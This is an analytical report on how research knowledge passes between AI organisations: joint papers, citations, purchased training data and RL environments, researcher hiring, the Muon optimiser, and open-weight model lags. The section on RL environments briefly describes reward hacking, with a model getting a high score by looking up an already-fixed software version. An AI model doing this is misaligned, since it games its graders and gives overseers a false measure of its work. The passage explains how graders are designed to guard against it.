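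Microsoft Research Asia had the most joint papers of any company laboratory (612), followed by Alibaba (544). Eight of the ten leading academic institutions were Chinese. (The researchers count nine, but Nanyang Technological University is in Singapore.) These rankings depend on the choice of conferences. Li and colleagues found that Google's research division had by far the most computer vision papers of any company (950), and that no Chinese company was among the top 15 in machine learning.

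The network's clustering coefficient measures how often two people who both work with a third person also work with each other. Li and colleagues calculated a version that gives frequent partnerships more weight, and found that it fell in all five fields. In 2020–24 it ranged from 0.32 at the general AI conferences to 0.55 in web research. Looser clusters give a new method more ways to spread beyond the group that found it. Partnerships have also become more durable. At the general AI conferences, the overlap between a productive author's collaborators in one five-year period and the next reached 0.16, up from at most 0.03 in the 2000s. This overlap is the number of people on both lists divided by the number on either, so if the lists are equally long, 0.16 means that a little over a quarter of the collaborators carried over. Both measures track individuals, not organisations, so a tight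 cluster might be several allied laboratories or one company's team.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. If five companies each publish a fifth of the papers, the index is 5 × 0.2², or 0.2. If one publishes 60 percent and the others 10 percent each, it is 0.4. Mendonça, Silva and Damásio applied the index to journal articles from Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft in *The knowledge base of Big Tech*. In the main subject areas, it has tended to fall since 2010, which means publishing has become more even among the five. The companies' partners are mostly American universities, especially in California, and the foreign country they work with most is China.

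Co-authorship leaves out the commonest way of using outside research, which is to read it. Citations help with that. Li and colleagues compare the citations from one field to another with the number expected from the fields' sizes, and the same calculation would work for organisations:

expected citations from i to j = (i's share of papers) · (j's share of papers) · (all citations)

If a company writes 2 percent of a field's papers, a university writes 1 percent, and the field contains a million citations, the formula predicts 200 citations from the company to the university. If there are 500, the company cites the university 2.5 times as often as their sizes would suggest. Li and colleagues found that computer vision papers cited machine learning at 0.8 times the expected rate in the early 2000s and 1.3 times in 2020–24. Machine learning papers continued to cite computer vision at well below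 the expected rate, so the reliance was mostly one-way.

### Whose ideas spread

Companies could write few papers and still supply most of the ideas that others use. Giziński and colleagues tested this by following terms through the citations among 166,455 AI papers, up to 2020. They wanted terms that spread because researchers read about them, rather than ordinary words that everyone uses anyway. So they gave each term a score:

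score = frequency · (reuse rate / spontaneous rate)

The reuse rate is the share of papers using a term among those that cite a paper with it, and the spontaneous rate is the share among those that don't. A term's score is the share of abstracts it appears in, multiplied by its reuse rate and divided by its spontaneous rate. For example, a term that appears in 1 percent of abstracts, with a reuse rate of 20 percent and a spontaneous rate of 0.5 percent, scores 0.01 × 0.2 / 0.005, or 0.4. Giziński and colleagues kept the 251 terms that scored above 0.25 and occurred at least 20 times. About 80 percent of them were real research topics, but the list also included "paper" and "results".

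They then calculated the reuse rate separately for terms in papers from universities, large technology companies, companies in general and mixed teams. Averaged over all terms, the rates for universities and companies did not differ significantly. But when the same term appeared in papers from different groups, other researchers were most likely to reuse it after citing a paper from a large technology company and least likely after citing one from a university. Both results can be true because universities produce a much wider range of terms.

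This is evidence about who spreads ideas, but only weak evidence about who has them first. If a university group invents a method and a Google paper makes it popular, Google gets the higher reuse rate. A paper that cites both sources also counts as a success for both. To find the originator, a researcher would have to trace each term to its earliest paper and check where the authors worked at the time. The data also end before ChatGPT, so they miss the methods behind current models.

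Joint papers did well on a simpler measure, whether a paper was cited at all. Within the dataset, 46 percent of papers by mixed teams from universities and large technology companies had at least one citation, compared with 39 percent of papers by those companies alone and 35 percent of purely academic ones. Among cited papers, the mixed teams had no clear advantage over the companies. More than half the papers in every group had no citations, so a plain count of papers consists mostly of work that nobody in the dataset built on. Citations are also only a rough guide to value, since they measure attention rather than the computing power or time that an idea saved.

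### Research that never becomes a paper

A company that stops publishing a line of research disappears from all these measures, even if it is doing more of that research than before. Giziński and colleagues cite work by Roman Jurowetzki and colleagues (2021), who found that the longer researchers stay in industry, the more of their high-impact work becomes private.

Companies in general have not stopped publishing. The published output of the five companies that Mendonça and colleagues studied grew by 7.8 percent a year between the early 2010s and early 2020s, compared with 5.6 percent for all scientific articles. On arXiv, papers with only company authors made up about 9 percent of the total in both 2021 and 2025, after reassignment. But these figures include research on advertising, hardware and many other topics, so a frontier company could stop describing how it trains its best models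 without visibly changing the totals.

Frontier companies' publications are also unusually hard to count. Giziński and colleagues note that Anthropic publishes research in interactive formats that the standard paper databases exclude. Mendonça and colleagues left out preprints and anything without a digital object identifier, the permanent code that publishers assign to a paper. A drop in indexed papers could therefore reflect more secrecy or only a shift to blog posts. Measuring how much less a frontier company publishes would require counting its papers, preprints and web reports together and dividing by the number of its research staff. It would also require a separate count of how many of these publications describe training methods in enough detail to copy.

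Estimates of how much companies rely on outside researchers depend heavily on how much research goes unpublished. Among 2025 arXiv papers with a company author and a known affiliation, academics held about 36 percent of the author places if they made up half of each joint team, and 54 percent if they made up three quarters. If a frontier company's papers had the same mix, but it published only a tenth of its research and did the rest alone, outsiders would supply about 4 to 5 percent of its total research effort. If it used contractors for the unpublished work, their contribution could make the figure much higher, but it would not appear in any database of papers.

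Double affiliations push the estimates the other way. If a professor also works part-time for a company, a paper they wrote alone can count as a collaboration between the university and the company. When an academic moves to a company, their later papers are classified differently, even if the research stays the same.

### Why faster publishing is not faster progress

The number of AI papers on arXiv rose 3.6-fold between 2021 and 2025. This may overstate the growth in L, the research effort in the research equation. The same person is counted again on every paper, so the number of researchers may have grown much less. AI can also make papers quicker to write without speeding up the research. Maganur and Kejriwal mention estimates that language models helped to prepare more than 10 percent of recent papers in some venues.

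Citation speed looks more like a measure of pace, but it also depends on preprints and the number of papers. Among papers that collected at least 25 citations, Li and colleagues found that the average time to reach 25 fell from about 1,150 days to 700. Some of this drop comes from preprints, which researchers can cite months before a conference publishes the paper. One computer vision paper from 2022 reached 25 citations one day after its publication date. And when several times as many papers are citing earlier work, a paper of the same importance will reach 25 citations sooner, even if other laboratories take just as long to adopt its method.

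## Measuring research that is bought and researchers who are hired away

Counts of papers largely miss outside research that organisations obtain by buying it from a supplier or hiring the person who did it. Contracts and prices give some idea of how much companies buy, and employment records show where researchers go. Neither kind of data can be used directly in the research equation, because much of what AI companies buy isn't research, and a researcher who changes employer doesn't add anyone to the field.

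### What suppliers sell

Data suppliers recruit experts to write example answers for AI models or grade the models' own answers. One of the largest, Mercor, had more than 30,000 contractors in early 2026, including doctors, lawyers and programmers, according to Minfin's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026). The industry paid up to $100 an hour for work ranging from financial analysis to teaching xAI's chatbot Grok about internet memes.

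Suppliers also sell environments for reinforcement learning, which are the settings in which a model works during training. The model attempts a task several times, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful strategies more likely. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI companies for the research institute Epoch AI, give the example of a copy of Excel. The model has to build a table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the table with a reference solution. In another example, the environment is a software project with a bug, and the grader runs the project's tests.

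Useful tasks are hard to make. A model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always completes, because all its attempts get the same score. Several interviewees therefore wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 percent. The grading also has to prevent "reward hacking", in which the model gets a high score without doing the task, for instance by looking up a later version of the software that already contains the fix.

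These tasks have become important because developers now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* attributes 18 months of gains at OpenAI to reinforcement learning and other training after the initial stage, since o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the same underlying model, GPT-4o. The tasks contributed to those gains, but so did OpenAI's own methods and computing power. Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025) reports that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who has invested in the environment company Prime Intellect, was optimistic about environments but pessimistic about reinforcement learning itself.

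### What AI companies spend

Prices vary widely with the quality and complexity of the work. Barber and Denain collected these figures:

| Purchase | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Simple copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Contract with an environment supplier | often six or seven figures a quarter |
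| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

In September 2025 the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Its actual spending may have differed. The amount discussed is small compared with computing costs. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing power for research and development in 2026.

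Yet a cheap input can determine how much a company gets out of an expensive one. Mechanize, which builds training environments, estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing power per task. A developer that spent $1 billion on tasks at $200 to $2,000 each would get 500,000 to 5 million tasks, and training on all of them would cost $1.2 billion to $12 billion. Training on a bad task would therefore waste more money on computing power than the task itself cost.

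Suppliers' revenue can also be used to make estimates. The Chinese technology reporter 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, relays figures that The Information took from a financial document. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and about 91 percent came from companies that build foundation models, the large general models behind products such as ChatGPT. The same article reports that revenue grew by 70 percent in a year. If so, Mercor's sales must have shrunk in the second half of 2025, which is hard to reconcile with its growth before and since. The only source for Surge AI is weaker. *Silicon Valley bets big on ‘environments’ to train AI agents*, an unsigned All Global News article, puts the company's 2024 revenue at about $1.2 billion.

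Supplier revenue is likely to become a worse guide to what frontier companies buy. Mercor expects foundation-model companies to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports that, when the company raised the money in November 2026, its chief executive, Brendan Foody, wrote that it was bringing its testing and training services to businesses across the economy. Frontier companies are also building more environments themselves, which saves them the supplier's margin and keeps their training priorities confidential. A drop in their purchases could therefore mean that the same work has moved in-house.

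A supplier that can sell the same environment to several customers at almost no extra cost will want an exclusive buyer to pay for the lost sales. An exclusive price 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price therefore suggests that suppliers expect about that many customers for a good environment. If so, a non-exclusive purchase may help a company's rivals nearly as much as the company itself.

### Separating production from research

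Work counts as research effort, L in the equation, if its result improves later models or tasks without anyone having to repeat the work. A new way to stop models from cheating a grader counts because developers can use it in thousands of other tasks. The five-hundredth spreadsheet exercise from the same template may improve the next model, as more chips would, but that alone doesn't make it research effort.

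| Work | Mostly |
|---|---|
| Grading answers with an existing marking scheme | production |
| Writing more tasks from a template | production |
| Copying a website | production |
| Designing a grader that models can't trick | research |
| Finding out which mix of easy and hard tasks teaches a model most | research |

Most of the paid hours probably go to production rather than research. Business Insider surveyed more than 60 data workers, and Minfin reports that they often found the job monotonous and chaotic. People who build environments told Barber and Denain that writing good tasks takes subject knowledge and prompting skill more than machine learning skill. AI companies also have a reason to keep the most research-like environments in-house, since they know more about AI research than their suppliers do.

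Mercor's figures allow a rough estimate of the research it sells. Foundation-model companies paid it about $560 million in the first half of 2026. Contractors get about two thirds of revenue, which would be $370 million. At an average of $100 an hour, that pays for 3.7 million hours, or about 3,700 people working full-time for six months. If 5 to 30 percent of those hours were research, Mercor's customers together gained the equivalent of about 190 to 1,100 researchers. An average wage of $50 would double both numbers, but the estimate depends more on the research share, which nobody has measured.

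Counting hours also misses the work that suppliers automate. Foody said that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries. AI companies' own models may therefore do some of the work that the companies buy from Mercor.

### Scale AI and the trouble with a shared supplier

Scale AI sold data to many of the leading American developers, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. In June 2025, Meta hired Scale's Alexandr Wang to run its new AI laboratory and paid about $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale. Within days, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, had expected to pay it about $200 million that year but now planned to leave. OpenAI also confirmed that it was ending its work with Scale, though it had begun to do so before the deal.

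The customers had reason to worry because an order for training data reveals what the buyer wants its next model to do. If a company suddenly orders thousands of tasks in tax law, anyone who sees the order can guess its plans. Scale promised to protect its customers' data, and there is no public evidence that Meta learned anything from that data. The departures show that rivals thought the information was worth protecting, but they are weaker evidence than a leak would be.

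They also show that Google did not regard Scale as irreplaceable. Scale therefore contributed less to Google's progress than a $200 million budget suggests, since Google could buy similar data elsewhere. Google lost only whatever time and quality it gave up in the switch. For example, if a supplier provides a fifth of a developer's tasks and takes three months to replace, the developer loses 5 percent of a year's tasks. The loss would be much larger if no other supplier could do the work.

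Something similar happened to Mercor. In March 2026 it suffered a supply-chain attack, in which intruders get in through software that a company uses but did not write. Meta suspended its work with Mercor and had not resumed it by July, according to a Wired report that 茄子 cites. Mercor's revenue nevertheless reached a new high in that half-year. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July Mercor also bought Deeptune, an environment start-up that Mercor's chief executive had backed.

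So Mercor could grow without one of the largest AI companies as a customer, and Google could plan to do without Scale. The model includes a supplier separately only if a frontier company could not continue without it, and neither supplier seems to meet that condition. But each case involves only one customer or one supplier. If most developers depended on the same supplier, a breach could expose all their plans at once, and a shutdown could delay all their models.

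### Who keeps the results

Some researchers see outsourcing mainly as a way for large companies to take other people's knowledge. Rikap and Lundvall (2020), in *Big Tech, knowledge predation and the implications for development*, argue that Google, Amazon and Microsoft each run a "corporate innovation system", a network of universities, start-ups and other organisations that carry out steps of the company's innovation under its general direction. In what they call "predation", the company then combines the pieces and keeps most of the profit.

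They support the claim by comparing how often each company shares authorship of its papers and how often it shares ownership of its patents. The data cover papers up to 2019 and patents up to 2017.

| Company | Papers with outside co-authors | Patents with outside co-owners | First share divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 87.3% | 0.13% | about 675 |
| Microsoft | 78.3% | 0.21% | about 370 |
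| Google | 82.3% | 0.3% | about 270 |

(The published ratios run from 27,000 to 87,000. They are about 100 times too high because the calculation divides a percentage by a plain fraction.)

The gap is still very large after this correction, but it is hard to interpret. The patents cover everything these companies invent, including hardware and warehouse equipment that no university worked on. Joint owners may also need each other's consent to license or enforce a patent, so partners often prefer a contract that gives one of them the patent and the other a payment. A better test would check who patented the inventions described in joint papers and who was paid for them.

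In *China's catching-up in Artificial Intelligence*, Lundvall and Rikap (2022) report that Alibaba and Zhejiang University developed a video-editing tool together and agreed to set up joint research institutes, but had not applied for any joint patents by May 2021. They also note that companies often keep AI techniques secret, in which case patents are a poor record of who controls them.

Rikap and Lundvall cite interviews in which academics with grants from technology companies said that the companies avoided discussing new products with them and seldom shared profits. The companies did not give them internal data either. By contrast, anyone can use open-source software, including the outsiders who help write it. Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* reports that 41 percent of contributors to TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, did not work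 for Google in 2018. That is a large share, but it counts a person who fixed one line the same as a person who wrote thousands.

Even a perfect record of ownership would show who profits from research, not how fast research moves. If a university and a company find a method that halves the cost of training, algorithmic efficiency doubles for anyone who uses it, whoever owns the patent. Ownership affects the pace only through its later effects. The owner might stop others from using the method, or the university might lose interest in further joint work, but the profits might also pay for more research. Rikap and Lundvall themselves write that it is "less obvious" how these companies affect the rate of innovation than how they affect its direction.

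Rikap has also argued that concentrated knowledge could slow economic growth, since growth depends on inventions and on the further inventions that build on them (University of Erfurt, *Rulers of their own governments*). This is a plausible inference, but not a measurement, and it probably doesn't apply equally to every company. Rikap (2024), in *Varieties of corporate innovation systems*, labels Amazon's strategy "secrecy", because Amazon takes in as much knowledge as it can and lets out little, and Google's "university", because Google focuses on fundamental research. She finds that Google's ways of capturing the results have not given it a clear business advantage. If so, much of the value of Google's research has gone to others.

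### Partnerships that may narrow the search

Large technology companies also fund start-ups. By October 2023, Google's parent company Alphabet was among the top five investors in 859 of them and Microsoft in 590, according to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Intellectual monopolization*. These investments often include credit for computing power that the start-ups need for their experiments and could not otherwise afford.

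The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *The Dilemma of AI Alliances* (2025) summarises the concerns of the legal scholars Josef Drexl and Daria Kim about such partnerships. In return for computing power, data or money, a technology company might impose conditions on how a developer licenses its models or what kind of innovation it pursues. Drexl and Kim treat competition as a process of discovery, in which nobody knows beforehand which approach will work. A partnership can therefore do harm by reducing the number of independent approaches, even if prices stay low. They argue that existing competition law deals poorly with this risk, using Microsoft's partnerships with OpenAI and Mistral as examples. They don't claim that openness is always better, since some control over resources may be a legitimate competitive advantage.

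Their argument is a legal one about a risk, and outsiders can rarely check it because the contracts are mostly secret. Even with better information, the effect on pace would be hard to judge, as Common Wealth's account of OpenAI shows. It claims that before ChatGPT came out, Microsoft pressed OpenAI to stop developing more advanced models and build an application from an existing one. That would have slowed capability research at first. But ChatGPT's success then led Microsoft to commit another $10 billion, which paid for far more research than the delay could have prevented.

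### Who leaves universities

Hiring is the other channel that mostly doesn't show up in papers. The best long-run data come from a study of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States, summarised by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. The study linked publication records to Census Bureau data on employers and earnings over two decades. The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019.

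Pay is an obvious reason for researchers to leave academia for industry. Adjusted for inflation, earnings at the top 1 percent level in industry rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million, while top academic salaries rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The best-paid researchers in industry went from earning about twice as much as the best-paid academics to about five times as much. Average academic salaries fell over the same period.

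Industry pay began rising sharply around 2012, when AlexNet showed how well neural networks could recognise images. Moves from universities accelerated around 2017, when the transformer appeared. Young researchers accounted for most of the increase, and many went to firms that had at least 1,000 employees and were at least 20 years old. That age threshold excludes some of the best-known employers, including Google before 2018 and Meta for the whole period studied. The data also end before Anthropic was founded, so they can't show whether frontier companies attract the same people today.

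Researchers who left academia for good wrote 65 percent fewer papers a year and took out more than six times as many patents. But the share who patented at all rose by only 6 percentage points, so a small group probably accounts for much of the increase in patents. The earnings of the researchers who left rose by 63 percent compared with those of similar researchers who changed jobs within academia.

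### When companies help basic science

A company might give a researcher the means to do work that was impossible at a university. *I, Google* (Yue, 2023), a National Bureau of Economic Research conference paper, examines when this benefit outweighs the drawback of working on what the company wants.

His example is Geoffrey Hinton, who moved from the University of Toronto to Google. There he worked on distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Researchers at Cornell had developed the basic idea nearly a decade earlier. With Google's computing power and its private speech and image data, Hinton's team made it work for neural networks at scale. A conference rejected the resulting paper, but it had more than 14,000 citations by May 2023. Google wanted smaller models for practical uses such as running on phones, and the work also turned out to be valuable science.

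Yue turns this into a simple model. A researcher has several possible projects, each with a scientific value and a commercial value. At a university, the researcher picks the one with the highest scientific value. A company steers the choice towards commercial value but provides more resources. If those resources multiply the scientific result by r, the company's involvement helps science when

r · S_company > S_university

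where S_company is the scientific value of the project chosen at the company, before the extra resources, and S_university is the value of the project chosen at the university. Suppose the best academic project is worth 10 and the company's choice is worth 8. With r at 1.5, the company's project yields 12 and science gains. If the company's choice is worth only 6, it yields 9 and science loses.

Yue studied 3,965 researchers who worked for a university and a company at the same time, and compared the papers each wrote with their university and company teams. At leading AI conferences, papers with corporate involvement averaged 115 citations, compared with 38 for other papers. Most of that gap arose because companies attract better researchers. For the same researcher, corporate involvement raised citations by 12 to 44 percent, depending on the method.

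The pattern fits the model fairly well. The gain was 7 percent for papers near the bottom of the citation ranking and 16 percent near the top, as expected if companies' resources help most when commercial and scientific interests coincide. The gain was also larger at companies that published more research, and the researchers shifted towards topics such as language processing and away from medicine and physics. However, researchers may save their most promising ideas for the better-equipped team, in which case the company gets credit for ideas it did not improve.

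The citation gain Yue found is too small to offset the loss of papers in the Chicago study. If someone who leaves a university writes 35 percent as many papers as before, and each gets 12 to 44 percent more citations, their papers collect only 39 to 50 percent as many citations in total. This estimate is rough because Yue's researchers kept their university jobs. Part-time appointments may therefore preserve more open research than full-time moves.

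### Moves between companies and countries

Researchers who change companies take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed. The investment firm SignalFire found in its 2025 *State of Talent Report* that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and almost eleven times as likely in the case of DeepMind. This suggests that know-how flowed mainly towards Anthropic, but part of the imbalance could come from how quickly Anthropic was hiring. A fair comparison would divide the number of moves by the number expected from each company's size and hiring, much as the collaboration index does for joint papers.

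Researchers also move between countries. The Chicago study found that the American-born share of AI researchers in American industry fell by 5.5 percentage points, almost entirely because the shares from China and India rose. Knowledge can also reach a foreign company without anyone emigrating. Lundvall and Rikap report that Alibaba opened three research centres in the United States and that Chinese companies' American laboratories employed former Microsoft scientists. This evidence is several years old, and political tension between the United States and China may have changed the pattern since.

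Some researchers leave to start their own companies. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, later founded Thinking Machines Lab. Founders have to leave behind their employer's code and computing power, but they can often buy data from the same suppliers. Thinking Machines Lab, OpenAI and Anthropic are all customers of one such supplier, Mercor. Outsourcing therefore makes it easier for departing researchers to catch up, which favours a distributed takeoff over a local one. This applies only to human researchers, because AI systems are not free to resign.

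### Counting what a move adds and removes

When a researcher is hired away, the new employer gains knowledge and the old one loses the person's future research and teaching. An estimate should keep these two effects separate.

| | Gain at the new employer | Loss at the old employer |
|---|---|---|
| Professor joins a company | academic knowledge, and research with more computing power | open papers and the training of students |
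| Researcher joins a rival company | private know-how | future work, though colleagues still know much of the same |
| Researcher starts a company | know-how and a new approach | future work, and some research time lost to fundraising |

None of these moves immediately changes the number of researchers in the field. They change the pace of progress only if the person who moves becomes more or less productive, if knowledge reaches people who did not have it, or if fewer new researchers enter the field later.

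The last of these is slow but can become large. Suppose a professor trains one new researcher a year, each of whom takes five years to graduate. A company hires the professor, whose research becomes 50 percent more productive there. The university doesn't fill the post, though current students finish their degrees. The field gains half a researcher's work each year from the start. From the sixth year on, it also misses one more graduate every year. After t years, for t above 5, the totals in years of research work are

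gain = 0.5 · t

loss = (t − 5)² / 2

The loss exceeds the gain after almost eight years. If half the missing students find another supervisor, this takes a little over nine years. If the university hires an equally good replacement, there is no loss.

So hiring professors can speed up AI research for most of a decade even if it eventually slows that research down. Whether the slowdown matters depends on how soon AI systems can do the work those missing students would have done.

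## Estimating how fast ideas pass between organisations and what they are worth

To put a number on the knowledge that a hire, a purchase or a paper carries to another organisation, an analyst can take one idea at a time and estimate its delay, its surviving share and its effect on later research. The delay runs from the originator's first working result to the receiver's first use of the idea. The surviving share is how much of the gain the receiver still gets in its own systems, which may be larger or built differently:

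surviving share = ln(receiver's gain) / ln(originator's gain)

The formula uses logarithms because efficiency gains multiply. If a method doubles the originator's efficiency and raises the receiver's 1.41-fold, the surviving share is one half, because two successive 1.41-fold gains make one doubling. The calculation for linked organisations depends on the effect on later research, which is the extra progress the receiver makes because it has the idea.

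### From a speed contest to Kimi K2

The Muon optimiser is a good case for practising these estimates because many of its users published dates and measurements. An optimiser is the part of a training program that calculates how to change a model's parameters after each batch of data. AdamW was the standard optimiser for nearly a decade.

Muon came out of an open contest. In early 2024 Andrej Karpathy released code that trained a small, 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to a set level of accuracy in the equivalent of 45 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Volunteers then competed to reach the same level faster and published their code. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives the record as 3 minutes in January 2025 and 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year.

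Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices, and a few directions of change usually dominate each update to a matrix. Keller Jordan, who developed Muon with several collaborators, suspected that this drowns out rarer directions that matter for learning. Muon makes all directions about equally strong. Doing so exactly would take too long, so it puts the strength x of every direction through this formula five times:

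x → 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

Strengths of 0.9 and 0.1 become about 0.82 and 0.34 after one round, then 0.95 and 0.99 after two. The arithmetic adds less than 1 percent to the computation in a typical training run.

On 15 October 2024 the optimiser Muon set a record in a training-speed contest, improving speed by 35 percent. This is better evidence than most papers on optimisers offer, since they often compare a new method with a badly tuned AdamW. Anyone who could tune AdamW well enough to beat Muon could have taken the record back, but seven researchers set the next 12 records, all with Muon.

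It was still unclear whether Muon would work in large models. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, reported that it did 19 weeks later, on 24 February 2025, in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025). Its researchers had to add weight decay, which keeps parameters from growing too large, and adjust the size of the updates so that different parts of the model changed at similar rates. They also wrote a version that divides the work among many chips without using too much memory. According to *MuonAll* (2025), the company released Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model trained this way on 5.7 trillion tokens (short pieces of text).

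Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, followed in July 2025, nine months after the contest record. At larger scales, Muon let some attention scores grow until they threatened to destabilise training. Moonshot therefore added a step that shrinks the responsible parameters whenever a score passes a limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, and DeepSeek-V4, as competing models that also used Muon.

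Estimates of the saving vary widely. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) gives the lowest, while *Muon* (2025), which tests the optimiser alongside other design changes, supports Moonshot's estimate.

| Date | Test | Saving compared with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | contest, 124 million parameters | 26% less time |
| 2024 | 1.5 billion parameters | 25% less time |
| February 2025 | Moonshot's scaling tests | 48% less computing power |
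| May 2025 | *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining*, up to 4 billion parameters | 10–15% fewer tokens |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2, 1 trillion parameters | no direct comparison |
| September 2025 | *Muon*, several model sizes | 48–52% less computing power |

A direct comparison for Kimi K2 would have required training the whole model twice. If we treat the contest's gain as the originator's, the other figures imply a surviving share between about 0.35 and 2.4. The share can exceed 1 because Moonshot improved the method, though some of the spread comes from comparing figures for time, tokens and computing power. If efficiency triples every year, a 48 percent saving is worth about seven months of progress and a 10 percent saving about one month.

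Muon also reduces the compute each experiment needs. With the larger saving, Moonshot could run 93 percent more training trials on the same experimental compute. If trials were the only research input and λ were 0.5, Moonshot would find improvements 39 percent faster with the larger saving and 5 percent faster with the smaller one, before allowing for rising difficulty.

The estimated delay depends on the start date. David Carlson and colleagues tried an idea similar to Muon in 2015. Mark Tuddenham and colleagues tried another version in 2022 but reported that a well-tuned standard method did better. Counting from 2015 would give a delay of about ten years, but for most of that time nobody had good evidence that the idea was worth adopting, so the contest record is a better starting point for estimating transfer. The end date is also uncertain, because Moonshot must have used Muon for some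 time before it published.

Muon is also an unusually successful example. One commenter on *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* doubted that the contest would help large developers much, comparing it to hobbyists finding better ways to grow a common bacterium. Muon clearly did help them, but someone would have to check every improvement in the contest's history to find out how often such transfers happen.

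### How far open-weight models lag

Few ideas can be traced as clearly as Muon, so analysts more often compare finished models. They usually take an open-weight model and find out how long ago a closed model, whose parameters are private, first performed as well. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January on the institute's index of general capability. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this gap as slightly wider than in October 2025, when the estimate was about three months.

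*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares models only on hacking skills, using 70 short tasks and longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap seemed to have narrowed. It may have widened again since, as Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months for the newer GLM-5.3, though on a different set of cyber tests.

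Public benchmarks probably make open models' lag look too short. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public questions and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers of open models may have trained on the public questions or on very similar ones. But researchers often test open models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower their scores.

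These lags are also known only after an open model catches up. DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview on several tests 4.3 months after that model came out. If no open model has yet matched a closed model's ability, nobody knows how long that gap will last, and the average leaves it out. For example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) reports that in June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model already scored 60.

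The measured lag can replace part of the earlier calculation for choosing between one organisation and many. It already combines the time needed to copy ideas with the effect of ideas that stay private, so the ratio between the leader's stock of ideas and the rival's is

ratio = 2^(lag/T)

The leader's doubling time T is 7.6 months if efficiency triples every year and serves as a stand-in for its stock of ideas.

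| Measure | Lag | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| General capability index | 4 months | 1.4 |
| AISI's cyber tests | 4–7 months | 1.4–1.9 |
| Public benchmarks | 4–6 months | 1.4–1.7 |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months | 2.1–2.5 |

The general index is just below 1.5, the cut-off for treating the field as one unit. Results on the private benchmarks support modelling separate organisations with transfers between them. These benchmarks seem more reliable because they are harder for developers to train for.

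### Catch-up progress

A lag measures how long rivals take to reach an existing capability. Catch-up progress is how quickly the training compute needed for that capability falls once someone has reached it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, gives a detailed estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of a series of scores on a capability index, the paper draws a line through the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. The median line implies that the compute needed falls 16-fold each year, and a weighted average implies about 60-fold.

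*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three older estimates, which are much lower, at about 3- to 4-fold a year. Part of the difference is that the older figures mostly cover the initial stage of training, while MIRI's include the later stages. MIRI's lines also vary widely, from 2-fold a year at one score to 30,000-fold at another. A critic suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result, but leaving both out lowered the average only to 44-fold and did not change the median. Other objections seem stronger. Newer models may have more training aimed at benchmarks, and reasoning models move some of the computation from training to use. The researcher's own forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 200.

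The estimated rate at which training compute falls also depends on the start date. R1 used about a tenth as much training compute as o1, according to a very rough Epoch estimate. R1 was released 4.3 months after o1-preview, so compute fell at a rate of about 600-fold a year. If OpenAI had finished o1 four months before it released o1-preview, the rate would be 28-fold a year.

The best models may improve more slowly than the catch-up rate suggests, since followers know that the goal is achievable and can learn from the leader's models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that most of the saving may come from better data rather than new algorithms. If so, data suppliers could account for more of the catch-up than published methods do, and a rival could buy part of the improvement instead of discovering or copying it.

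### Copying, independent discovery or shared hardware

A short lag does not show that knowledge passed from the leader to the follower. Two companies may have had the same idea, or both may have bought a new generation of chips at the same time. Each explanation predicts different evidence:

| Explanation | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| Copied method | same arbitrary details, first used after the originator disclosed them |
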